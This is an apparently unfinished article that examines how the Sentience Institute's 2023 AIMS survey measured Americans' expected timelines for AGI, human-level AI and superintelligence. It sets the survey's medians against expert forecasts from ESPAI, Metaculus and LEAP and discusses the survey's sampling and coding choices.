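# The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey: when Americans expected AGI and superintelligence

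## Who was asked, and what the question said

In mid-2023 the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, asked 1,099 American adults how many years away they thought three milestones in artificial intelligence (AI) were. The median answer was two years for artificial general intelligence (about 2025) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence (about 2028).

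Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means an AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, unlike a chess program, which does only one. Human-level AI matches human ability, and superintelligence far exceeds it. These definitions are loose, but the respondents were given none at all and had to decide for themselves what would count, which makes the result rather hard to interpret.

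### The institute and its survey

The three questions were a small part of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which mostly asks how people regard sentient AI, meaning AI able to have positive and negative experiences. It asks, for example, whether such an AI would deserve respect or legal rights, and whether anyone should build one. The Sentience Institute has run the survey since 2021. Its press release on the 2023 results, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, describes the institute as a think tank working for "a better future for all sentient life". The public page for the data, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, by Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, gives the survey's purposes as tracking how opinion on these matters changes and supplying data on which other researchers can test their predictions.

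| Collection | Fieldwork | US adults | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 86 questions |
| Main 2023 | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | The same questions |
| Supplement 2023 | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 111 questions, including the three milestones |
| 2024 wave | November–December 2024 | 1,099, plus 1,510 from a second source | Main survey again |

Of the first three collections, only Supplement 2023 asked about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. The 2024 respondents were a new sample, and the second 1,099 in the table is a coincidence. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave and another supplement in 2025 but gives no figures from either.

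The result appears in more than one document, under different authors' names. The dataset page credits Supplement 2023 to Janet Pauketat, who led the project, and Jacy Reese Anthis, the institute's co-founder. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) also reports the medians. It adds Ali Ladak and Aikaterina Manoli as authors, and a peer-reviewed version came out in 2025. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), by a partly different team, uses the same 1,099 respondents to study support for regulation. Both papers date the fieldwork to May–July 2023, while the press release gives June–July, a difference too small to affect the forecast years.

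### How the sample was made

The institute recruited respondents through the polling company Ipsos rather than drawing names at random from the population. Ipsos used its own iSay panel along with Dynata, Disqo and other panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys online. It used quotas for age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income to match the census. The report on Main 2021, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), describes the method most fully, and the 2023 collections followed the same method.

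Anthis and colleagues aimed for 1,100 people in each collection and recruited more where needed to balance the demographics. They excluded anyone who had taken an earlier AIMS survey, so the first three samples do not overlap. Respondents who failed an attention check about halfway through the survey had to leave and were excluded from the analysis.

The raw sample for Supplement 2023 was close to its targets. Bullock and colleagues compared it with the 2021 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey, and no category differed by as much as two percentage points. The biggest gap was among people with some college education but no degree, who made up 18.7% of the sample and 20.6% of the population.

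Weighting then corrects the remaining differences between the sample and the census. The researchers used raking, or iterative proportional fitting, which corrects one characteristic at a time. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. People from households with incomes under $25,000 were 12.3% of the sample but 10.7% of the population, so a correction for income multiplies their weights by 10.7/12.3, or about 0.87. A correction for education multiplies the weights of people with some college and no degree by roughly 20.6/18.7, or 1.10. The second correction slightly disturbs the first, so the procedure repeats the corrections until every characteristic matches the census at once. A weighted median is the answer with half of the total weight, rather than half of the people, on either side. Because raking matches each characteristic separately, it does not guarantee the right number of, say, low-income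 graduates over 55.

Weighting also reduces precision somewhat, because a sample in which some people count for more than others behaves like a smaller one. The 1,232 respondents in Main 2021 provided only about as much information as 942 unweighted ones. For Main 2023, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) gives an effective sample of 1,109 out of 1,169. Before weighting, the Supplement 2023 sample was at least as close to the census as the Main 2023 sample, so the weights probably changed its medians very little.

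The institute quotes a margin of error of about ±3%. This is the textbook figure for a simple random sample of 1,100 people and a percentage near one half:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,100) ≈ 0.03

The margin of error is in percentage points, not years. For a median, it means roughly that the population's true median could be anywhere between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the sample's answers. The number of years in that range depends on how close together the answers are.

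### What "nationally representative" means here

The formula assumes random sampling, which an online panel does not provide. The institute calls its samples nationally representative, meaning that they match the country's proportions on six demographic characteristics. That does not guarantee that every adult had a known chance of selection, or that the sample is typical in characteristics without quotas, such as interest in technology or willingness to answer 111 questions about AI. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that there are always selection effects in who takes surveys, however careful the sampling.

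Supplement 2023 provides some outside evidence on how much this matters, because it repeated two questions from the polling company YouGov. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was almost identical, at 69.1% in AIMS and 69% in YouGov's poll. In AIMS, 51.5% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 46% in YouGov's poll. These results are fairly reassuring, although YouGov also recruits from an online panel, and two panels could share the same fault.

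The institute ran its own, more direct test in 2024, and the results were less reassuring. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,099 respondents from the Ipsos panels with 1,510 from Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, recruited through its "Representative Sample" option. Even after weighting, the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. Small differences can be statistically significant in samples this large, but some of these were not small. For example, 66% of the Ipsos group supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific group. The Prolific respondents were also far more used to AI: 64% had talked with one, compared with 29% of the Ipsos respondents.

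The paper concludes that Prolific cannot readily replace a nationally representative sample on this subject. This seems fair, since the Ipsos sample was much closer to the census on education and income. Respondents' age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI mostly failed to explain the differences between the two samples; on moral concern for AI, such factors accounted for 4.3% of the gap. The two groups therefore differed in some way that nobody had measured and that weighting on demographics could not have removed. This is a problem for panels in general, because Ipsos panellists might differ from other Americans in the same way. The comparison covered the main AIMS items, which include a forecast for sentient AI but none for AGI, so it does not show how far the AGI median would move with a different panel.

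### The question and the permitted answers

Each forecasting question began "If you had to guess" and continued "how many years from now do you think that...?" The one on sentient AI ended "robots/AIs will be sentient". For AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, Anthis and colleagues print this opening and name the type of AI, but not the exact words that completed the sentence. They describe the results as expectations of when the first of each will be created, but respondents may not have read that phrase. The institute keeps the full survey materials on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive, where anyone repeating the question can copy the exact wording.

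Respondents could enter a number of years, say that the event had already happened, or say that it never would. On the sentience question in Main 2023, they typed 0 for "already" and -1 for "never", as Pauketat and colleagues explain in their 2023 report. The milestone questions had the same format. In Main 2021, 0 meant "never" and -1 meant "already", and the researchers swapped the codes afterwards. The medians above count "already" as zero years and leave out "never".

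The AGI question did not offer "not sure" as an answer, and the sentience results suggest that this matters. When the institute asked in 2023 whether AI could ever be sentient, 38.0% chose "not sure" and 23.8% said it never could. When it asked how many years sentience would take, only 10.0% answered "never". The authors warn against comparing the two questions directly, partly because only the first offered "not sure". Respondents with no view about AGI were asked to answer "if you had to guess", and had to give either a number or one of the two absolute answers. Some of the forecasts behind the two-year median are probably guesses of this kind.

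The rest of the survey may also have affected the answers. The milestone questions appeared in a survey entirely about AI, with items on human extinction, bans and the suffering of language models. Anthis and colleagues note that the results might differ if the same questions appeared in a general survey, and that merely asking about a subject can suggest to respondents that the researchers take it seriously. Pauketat and colleagues had similarly noted that Main 2021 likely implied that sentient AI was possible. The wording "How many years from now" also implies that AGI is possible, even though respondents could answer "never."

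### The terms left undefined

The researchers defined some terms at the start of the survey and again at the top of each page where the term appeared. They defined "robots/AIs" as "intelligent entities built by humans", with or without a body, including computer programs that solve problems. They described large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as algorithms that recognise, summarise and generate text after training on massive datasets. They also defined sentience, but not AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence.

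Anthis and colleagues deliberately kept definitions few and simple, to reduce the mental load on respondents and limit the influence of their own wording. In a post on the policy implications of AIMS, the Sentience Institute adds that it wanted a baseline of how the public ordinarily understands these words, which later surveys could build on as the discussion changes. It also points out that experts don't agree on definitions, and that even people who accept the same definition disagree about what evidence would show that an AI had met it.

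These are respectable reasons. A precise definition of AGI can take a paragraph, and many respondents would skim it. Leaving the term undefined may even be better for tracking how people react to a word they see in the news.

As a result, nobody knows what event a respondent had in mind when estimating a date. One person may have pictured a robot indistinguishable from a human, and another a somewhat better ChatGPT. Respondents had already read in the definition of "robots/AIs" that intelligent entities built by humans "may exist now", which could have encouraged the second reading. A typical explanation from the time would not have separated the three milestones either. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, from a canvassing of experts in autumn 2023, describes AGI as imitating the human capacity to learn, reason and carry out complicated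 tasks, and "at times even moving beyond" human ability, which also covers human-level AI and a good part of superintelligence.

Respondents did get one hint about what AGI meant, in a different part of the survey. In Supplement 2023, they were asked whether they supported banning "the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and 62.9% did. The phrase "that is smarter than humans" could describe an especially capable kind of AGI, or explain what AGI is. Respondents who took it as an explanation, and saw this question before the forecasts, would have been forecasting when something close to superintelligence would arrive. But if most respondents had done this, the median forecasts for AGI and superintelligence should have been about the same, and the AGI median was three years earlier.

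## How the medians were calculated and what they leave out

Anthis and colleagues counted every "already" as zero, dropped every "never", weighted the remaining answers to match the census, and took the median. Adding the median to 2023 gives the forecast year. The fieldwork ran from May to July, so the dates are strictly mid-2025 and mid-2028, but people who answer "5" rarely mean exactly five years.

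A median suits this question better than a mean because respondents could enter any number. In their 2021 report, Pauketat and colleagues mention that many people put sentient AI so far in the future that the regressions produced very large coefficients. A single answer of 1,000,000 years would add about 900 years to the mean of 1,100 answers but hardly move the median.

### What happens to "already" and "never"

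The median depends heavily on how answers are coded. In Main 2023, 20.0% of respondents said AI was already sentient and 10.0% said it never would be. Among those who expected sentient AI in the future, the median was ten years. It fell to five when Anthis and colleagues included the "already" answers as zeros.

Elsewhere, the paper is less clear about whether its medians include people who answered "already". When it reports a change since 2021, it refers to the "median of those expecting sentient AI in the future", which read literally is the ten-year figure, not the five-year one in the abstract. For AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, it mentions only that "never" answers were excluded. However, it lists their medians beside the five-year median for sentient AI, under the same rule, and the sentience median is five only if "already" counts as zero. The two-year median for AGI therefore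 almost certainly includes people who thought AGI existed in mid-2023.

An invented example shows the effect of each rule. Suppose 100 people with equal weights answer as follows:

| Answer | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Already (0 years) | 20 | 20 |
| 1 year | 8 | 28 |
| 2 years | 8 | 36 |
| 5 years | 13 | 49 |
| 10 years | 16 | 65 |
| 20 years | 10 | 75 |
| 50 years | 15 | 90 |
| Never | 10 | 100 |

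The institute's rule drops the "never" answers, which leaves 90 people. The middle falls between the 45th and 46th, who both said 5 years, so the median is 5 years. If "never" counts as the longest possible answer instead, the middle falls between the 50th and 51st people, and the median is 10 years. Dropping both "already" and "never" leaves 70 people, and the median is also 10 years.

The example matches the real sentience results in its shares of "already" and "never" answers and in its two medians, but the split among the other 70 people is made up.

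If a fraction *n* of respondents say "never", the published median is the answer (1 − *n*)/2 of the way through the whole sample, ordered from earliest to latest. With 10% saying "never", this is the 45th percentile, and with 30% it would be the 35th.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the exclusion affected the median for sentient AI. The five-year median is at the 45th percentile of all respondents. The ten-year median, which covers only those who expected sentience in the future, is at about the 55th, because 20% of respondents said "already" and half of the 70% who gave a number make up another 35%. The median of all respondents is the 50th percentile, so it must lie between five and ten years.

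In the same figures, a fifth of respondents thought sentient AI already existed, at least another quarter expected it within five years, and at least 45% said ten years or more, or never. The Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* summarises the earlier results by saying that the public expects all four kinds of AI "within 2–5 years", which understates how much respondents disagreed.

For AGI, Anthis and colleagues show the spread of answers in a chart and give only the median in their text. A two-year median means that at least half of the people who did not say "never" answered two years or less. This could describe a public in which 40% think AGI is already here and another 15% expect it within two years, or one in which 5% think it is here and 50% expect it within two years. Those answers are mostly forecasts only in the second case, so anyone who wants to use the median as a forecast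 should first check the data for the share who think AGI is already here.

Excluding "never" responses is defensible for learning when people who expect AGI think it will come. It is less suitable for describing what the public as a whole expects, because it removes the most sceptical respondents but none of the least sceptical. It is more accurate to say that the median was two years among respondents who thought AGI already existed or eventually would.

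### Round numbers and the margin of error

People who are guessing tend to choose round numbers, such as 5, 10 or 20 years, so the answers cluster at a few values and the median usually falls on one of them. The median can stay the same while many people change their answers, then jump when a few more do. In the invented example, if five of the 13 people who said 5 years had said 10 instead, the published median would have doubled.

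The clustering also determines how many years a margin of error of ±3 percentage points covers. Suppose 1,100 people had answered in the proportions of the invented example. If "never" is excluded, the 47th and 53rd percentiles are both 5 years, so the median appears to have no sampling error. If "never" is included, the 47th percentile is still 5 years but the 53rd is 10.

Anthis and colleagues leave confidence intervals out of their main results to keep them readable, and give the general ±3% instead. That is adequate for results such as "63% support a ban", but an interval in years would have been much more useful for the forecasts. Anyone with the data could calculate one by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing respondents, with replacement, and seeing how often the weighted median changes.

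### One number, and no "not sure"

Some of the problem arises before the answers are coded. Main 2023 included questions about sentient AI in several formats, and the answers are hard to reconcile. Anthis and colleagues found that only 38.2% of respondents accepted that AI sentience was possible when "not sure" was an option. On the "how many years" question, which didn't have that option, 90% either gave a date or said "already".

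At least 52% of the sample gave a date for sentient AI, or said it already existed, without having agreed that it was possible. At least 13.8% did so despite having said it was impossible, since 23.8% said that on one question and only 10.0% answered "never" on the other. Respondents also gave sentient AI an average chance of 64.1% within the next 100 years, which is odd given their median forecast of five years.

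The 2021 survey had shown the same pattern. Pauketat (2022) reported in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that 34.8% of respondents thought AI sentience was possible and 41.5% were uncertain. In the fuller 2021 report, Pauketat and colleagues noted that most people who did not rule sentience out expected it within 20 years. They concluded that the question format had affected the answers, with the yes-or-no question suggesting more uncertainty and the numerical question suggesting more belief that sentience would arrive soon.

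The question asked respondents to guess, so none of this makes them irrational. But the median counts a guess the same as a considered forecast. This problem may be worse for AGI, which was probably less familiar to most respondents than sentience.

A single number also leaves out how likely the respondent thinks the event is. If someone thinks AGI will probably arrive in two years but might well take 50, the survey records only the "2". AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, instead asks each person for several dates or probabilities, fits a curve to their answers and averages the curves. The result is the date by which the researchers collectively give the event a 50% chance. The AIMS median is the middle of many single guesses, so the two figures measure different things.

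### Did forecasts shorten between 2021 and 2023?

The Sentience Institute announced that people expected advanced AI "even sooner than they did in 2021". Only the forecast for sentient AI, which was in both years' surveys, offers any support for this, and that support is weak.

One reason for doubt is the swap in the number codes, which Pauketat and colleagues describe as a minor change in wording. A 0 meant "never" in 2021 and "already" in 2023. Converting the 2021 codes afterwards works only for respondents who followed the instructions, and 0 is a natural way to answer "now" when asked "how many years from now". Anyone who entered 0 with that meaning in 2021 was recorded as "never" and left out of the median.

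Every such mistake removes a zero-year answer and pushes the 2021 median later. In the invented example, if nine of the 20 people who meant "already" had typed 0 under the 2021 codes, the median would have been 10 years instead of 5. The timeline would then have appeared to halve under the 2023 codes without anybody changing their mind. Some respondents may have made the opposite mistake and typed -1, the 2021 code for "already", when they meant "never", but few people would type -1 without reading the instructions.

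There is some sign that this happened. Anthis and colleagues found significant changes between 2021 and 2023 in the shares of respondents answering "already" and "never" to the "how many years" question. But the answers did not change significantly when they asked directly whether any existing AI was sentient, a question with no codes to type. A real shift in opinion would probably have appeared in both questions. Counting how many people in 2021 typed 0 after saying that some AIs were already sentient could help test this further.

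The institute's own accounts also conflict:

| Account | 2021 median | 2023 median | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 report | 10 years | 5 years | Shorter by 3 years, not significant |
| Anthis and colleagues | 5 years | 5 years | Shorter, significant |
| Sentience Institute press release | Not given | 5 years | Shorter, significant |

Neither a fall from 10 years to 5 nor a median that stays at 5 matches a 3-year fall. Different calculations may explain part of this discrepancy. The change that Anthis and colleagues call significant is in the median that excludes "already" answers, which they give as ten years in 2023. They also say they generally test changes over time with a regression on the average response, and a few very large answers to an open-ended question can dominate an average. But these are guesses, and neither explains why one account gives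 the 2021 median as 10 years and another gives it as 5.

The question about the next 100 years is better evidence, because respondents answered it with a probability and the codes did not affect it. The average rose from 60.0% in 2021 to 64.1% in 2023, and both the 2023 report and the later paper call the increase significant. Americans probably became somewhat more inclined to expect sentient AI, but a four-point rise in the probability they gave for the next century is weak evidence that they expected it five years sooner.

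### Does the public expect AGI first?

The medians cannot establish the order in which Americans expected the milestones. In *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the Sentience Institute says they suggest that "the median U.S. adult" expects AI to become general first, and to reach human-level and superhuman intelligence shortly afterwards. That order would be interesting because many people would expect superintelligence to come last.

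There is no median adult who gave all three answers. The person in the middle on AGI may be far from the middle on superintelligence. Consider five invented respondents:

| Respondent | AGI | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| B | 5 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| C | 10 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| D | 1 year | 20 years | Never |
| E | 2 years | 50 years | Never |
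| Median, excluding "never" | 2 years | 5 years | 5 years |

The medians match the survey's. But three of the five expect human-level AI before AGI, and nobody expects human-level AI and superintelligence at the same time.

Because the researchers exclude "never" separately for each question, the medians can describe different groups of people. Respondents D and E, for example, gave late answers that count towards the median for human-level AI, but they are left out of the median for superintelligence because they answered "never". If many real respondents answered this way, excluding them would bring the two medians closer together. The apparent tie at five years may be partly due to this and partly due to the popularity of 5 as an answer.

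This five-person example is contrived, and the real answers are probably more orderly. The earlier median for AGI suggests that respondents tended to give it shorter timelines. They may have thought of it as an easier milestone, or more of them may have thought that ChatGPT already qualified. Finding out what order people expected would require counting how many respondents put AGI before human-level AI, how many put it after, and how many gave the same answer to both. The count should treat "never" as later than any number, so that sceptics are included.

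## How the answers compare with expert forecasts

In late 2023 the Sentience Institute compared its medians with forecasts from people who follow AI more closely, and concluded that the public's timelines were shorter. The public's median for AGI was two years. In December 2023 the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, was that the first general AI system would arrive in August 2032, nine years away. The institute also compared its results with the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), for which AI Impacts had surveyed 2,778 AI researchers that October. Together the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027.

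The public's forecast for human-level AI was about 19 years earlier than the researchers', but the surveys used different questions. In more recent surveys that asked both groups the same question, the public did not give earlier dates than the experts.

### What each group was forecasting

The comparison with Metaculus depends heavily on which of its questions is used. The institute also cited a forecast for "weakly general" AI, which its post gives as October 2026 in one sentence and March 2026 in another. Either date is only about a year after the public's estimate of 2025. The post also says that Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence two years after weakly general AI, and describes this as about 12 years away. The 12-year figure appears to be a mistake, since two years after October 2026 is late 2028, almost the same as the public's median for superintelligence. Adding a median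 delay to a median date is not strictly valid, but it is adequate for a rough comparison.

The Metaculus dates are so far apart because the two questions define general AI differently. Both require a single unified software system, as Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) specifies, so a collection of specialised programs would not count. For Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who can send text, images and audio try hard to tell it from a human. The prediction market Manifold uses the same criteria for its own version of the question. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. The question about weakly general AI leaves out the robotics and has easier tests, including school-level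 mathematics and an old Atari game. Both forecasts are for when somebody will have devised, tested and publicly announced such a system, which could be some time after it becomes possible.

ESPAI's milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers surveyed had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first ESPAI, explains that HLMI was an attempt to capture "human-level AI" or "general AI". The closest AIMS question is therefore the one on human-level AI, which had a median of 2028. HLMI is a more demanding standard than the one in an earlier survey, which required a machine only to carry out most professions as well as a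 typical human. ESPAI also asked about full automation of labour, which applies the same standard as HLMI to occupations instead of tasks.

| Milestone | Definition | Who answered | Form of the question | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (AIMS) | None | 1,099 US adults | One guess in years, "already" or "never" | 2025 |
| Human-level AI (AIMS) | None | The same adults | The same | 2028 |
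| Superintelligence (AIMS) | None | The same adults | The same | 2028 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes several tests of language, mathematics and game playing | Volunteer forecasters | Probabilities over a range of dates | March or October 2026 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and tests of robotics, knowledge and programming | Volunteer forecasters | Probabilities over a range of dates | August 2032 |
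| HLMI (ESPAI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 1,714 AI researchers | Three dates or three probabilities | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (ESPAI) | Machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 774 AI researchers | Three dates or three probabilities | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

An AIMS respondent who had something much easier than HLMI in mind could answer "two years" and agree with the researchers about everything.

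### How ESPAI arrived at 2047

The date 2047 comes from a calculation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they wrote to researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and heard back from 15% of those they reached. A random half of the participants said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team then combined the answers in three steps:

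1. They fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long right-hand tail, to each person's three points. This gives Fᵢ(t), the probability that person i assigns to HLMI within t years.
2. They averaged everybody's probabilities at each date: F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N.
3. They found the date at which F(t) reached 50%. It was 24 years away, in 2047.

If three researchers gave HLMI by 2047 chances of 90%, 50% and 10%, for example, the combined chance would be 50%.

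AIMS respondents each gave a single number without being told what it should represent. It could be the most likely year for AGI, the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, or the earliest year in which AGI seems a serious possibility. These dates can be far apart. For example, if someone's forecast follows a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 2 and their 50% date is 20 years away, their most likely date is only about 12 years away.

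*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the researchers' raw answers, which are easier to compare with AIMS. Among those who gave dates rather than probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, or 2043. The 15th percentile was seven years, so the public's answer of five years would have been among the earliest 15%. For a 10% chance of HLMI, however, the researchers' median was also five years.

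The surveys treated "never" answers differently, which probably widened the gap. The AIMS medians exclude them. When an ESPAI participant typed "never" or "infinity", Grace and colleagues recorded the answer as 100,000,000 years and kept it in the average, which lowers the curve. If one researcher in ten gave HLMI no chance at any date, the other nine would have to average about 56% (0.5/0.9) before the combined chance reached 50%.

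Other differences probably narrowed the gap between the two forecasts. ESPAI told the researchers to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The AIMS question included no such condition, so respondents who worried about war or a ban on AI could give a later date. Without the condition, the researchers' forecast would presumably have been later than 2047, and even further from the public's. ESPAI's instruction to consider feasibility also favours earlier dates, because a machine may be able to do a job years before anyone uses it for that job.

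### How far wording alone moves experts

The researchers' 50% date for full automation of labour was 2116, which was 69 years after their date for HLMI. The gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in October 2025, and they still do not know the cause. One possibility is the order of the questions. Before the surveyed researchers gave a date for full automation, they had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Dwelling on the hardest cases could well make full automation seem further off. The condition about scientific activity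 also appeared only before the HLMI questions.

Even for HLMI, the answers depended heavily on the form of the question. The combined 50% date was 17 years away for researchers asked for dates and 34 years away for those asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight. AIMS asked for a number of years, so 17 years, or 2040, is the fairer comparison, and it reduces the gap from 19 years to 12.

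Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much progress towards human-level performance their own field had made since they joined it, and extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years.

Adamczewski recommends combining the HLMI and full automation results, because the HLMI result has received much more attention than the other. His preferred combination gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would rather people quoted the range from 2048 to 2103 than any single year, which seems sensible because the single year depends so much on the analyst's choices.

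The public's date of 2028 is earlier than all of these 50% dates. But changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the AI researchers' date by 69 years, so leaving out the definition altogether could easily account for the 19-year gap between the public and the researchers.

### When experts and the public answer the same question

A better test is to give both groups the same definition and the same form of question. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, did this in May 2024, though they asked about subjective experience rather than AGI or superintelligence. They recruited 838 US adults, 825 of whom remained in the analysis, and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading venues. Everyone read a definition of subjective experience as having one's own viewpoint on the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain, and then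 forecast when an AI system would have it.

| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such an AI already existed | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that no AI ever will | 10% | 25% |

Half of each group gave probabilities for fixed dates and the other half gave dates for fixed probabilities. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, much as in ESPAI, and found no significant difference between the public's 50% dates and the other group's. The groups differed most clearly over whether it would happen at all, with the public more sceptical.

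The public's 50% date of 2050 is also 22 years later than the AIMS median for sentient AI, which was five years from 2023. The definitions cannot easily explain this gap, because Dreksler and colleagues asked about subjective experience, which is slightly broader than sentience and ought to arrive no later. They also used Prolific, whose members answer some AI questions differently from Ipsos panellists, but 22 years is probably too large a gap for a change of panel to explain. The form of the question seems a more likely cause, since Dreksler and colleagues asked explicitly for the date with a 50% chance, while AIMS respondents were asked for a guess.

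The public's 10% date was 2030, six years after that survey and close to the five-year AIMS median. For HLMI, the researchers' median 10% date was five years away, the same as the AIMS median for human-level AI. We would expect these similarities if many people, when told to guess, name a date when something might plausibly happen rather than one by which it has a 50% chance of happening. They may also be a coincidence, especially as the AIMS medians include people who thought the technology already existed.

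The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closer to the subject of AGI. It regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on its eighth wave, from April and May 2026. For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

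- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Participants estimated the probability that most of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

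Like the AIMS medians, the 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive. With an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% when the chance in the forecast that assumes arrival reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, which gives a date of roughly 2057. This is only an estimate, because the medians come from separate answers.

The post gives no public forecast for AGI, but it gives one for a narrower milestone, an AI model that succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The public's median forecast was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public also expected AI to matter less by 2040 than experts did. On a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, the average public forecast was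 7.25, against 8.06 for experts. LEAP's public group consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, so they may think harder about such questions than a typical AIMS respondent.

However, when the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked both experts and non-experts when computers would reach HLMI, for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the non-experts' estimates were typically decades earlier. That was before ChatGPT, and experts have since come to expect HLMI considerably sooner. The public's forecasts may really have been earlier than the experts' at one time, and perhaps still were in 2023, but the AIMS medians are weak evidence of this because the experts they are compared with answered different questions.

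### Expert forecasts since 2023

The ESPAI figures are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still used 2047 as the researchers' date for HLMI. That date is best quoted as a 2023 forecast, particularly since it had moved from 2060 to 2047 in just one year.

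The Metaculus forecast is more current, because forecasters can change their predictions at any time:

| When | Median date for the first general AI system |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | 2055 |
| December 2023 | August 2032 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 |

The figures for January 2022 and June 2025 come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), and the rest come from the Sentience Institute and Metaculus. Almost all of the change happened before the end of 2023. Since then the forecast has stayed between 2030 and 2033, and the Metaculus question is still open.

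Metaculus's question on weakly general AI was also still open in mid-2026, and its median forecast was September 2027, at least 11 months later than in late 2023. Part of the delay may be because the question requires someone to test one system on every task and announce the result.

Other forecasters gave similarly early dates. Participants in a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes these participants roughly as junior AI professionals who expect such a system by 2040 and think it might have horrible consequences, so they are hardly representative of experts in general.

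The experts in LEAP forecast 2050 and the forecasters on Metaculus 2030, a gap of about 20 years. That is as large as the 2023 gap between the American public and the AI researchers, though LEAP and Metaculus also use different definitions.

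## Other public polls, and what has happened since 2023

Surveys in 2018 and 2025 also found that about half of Americans expected very capable AI in ten years or less, and both surveys defined the AI they asked about. In the 2025 survey, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. AIMS had found almost the same number of years in 2023, so either people had moved their forecasts two years later, or they mostly used "two years" and "five years" to mean "soon".

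### The 2018 survey

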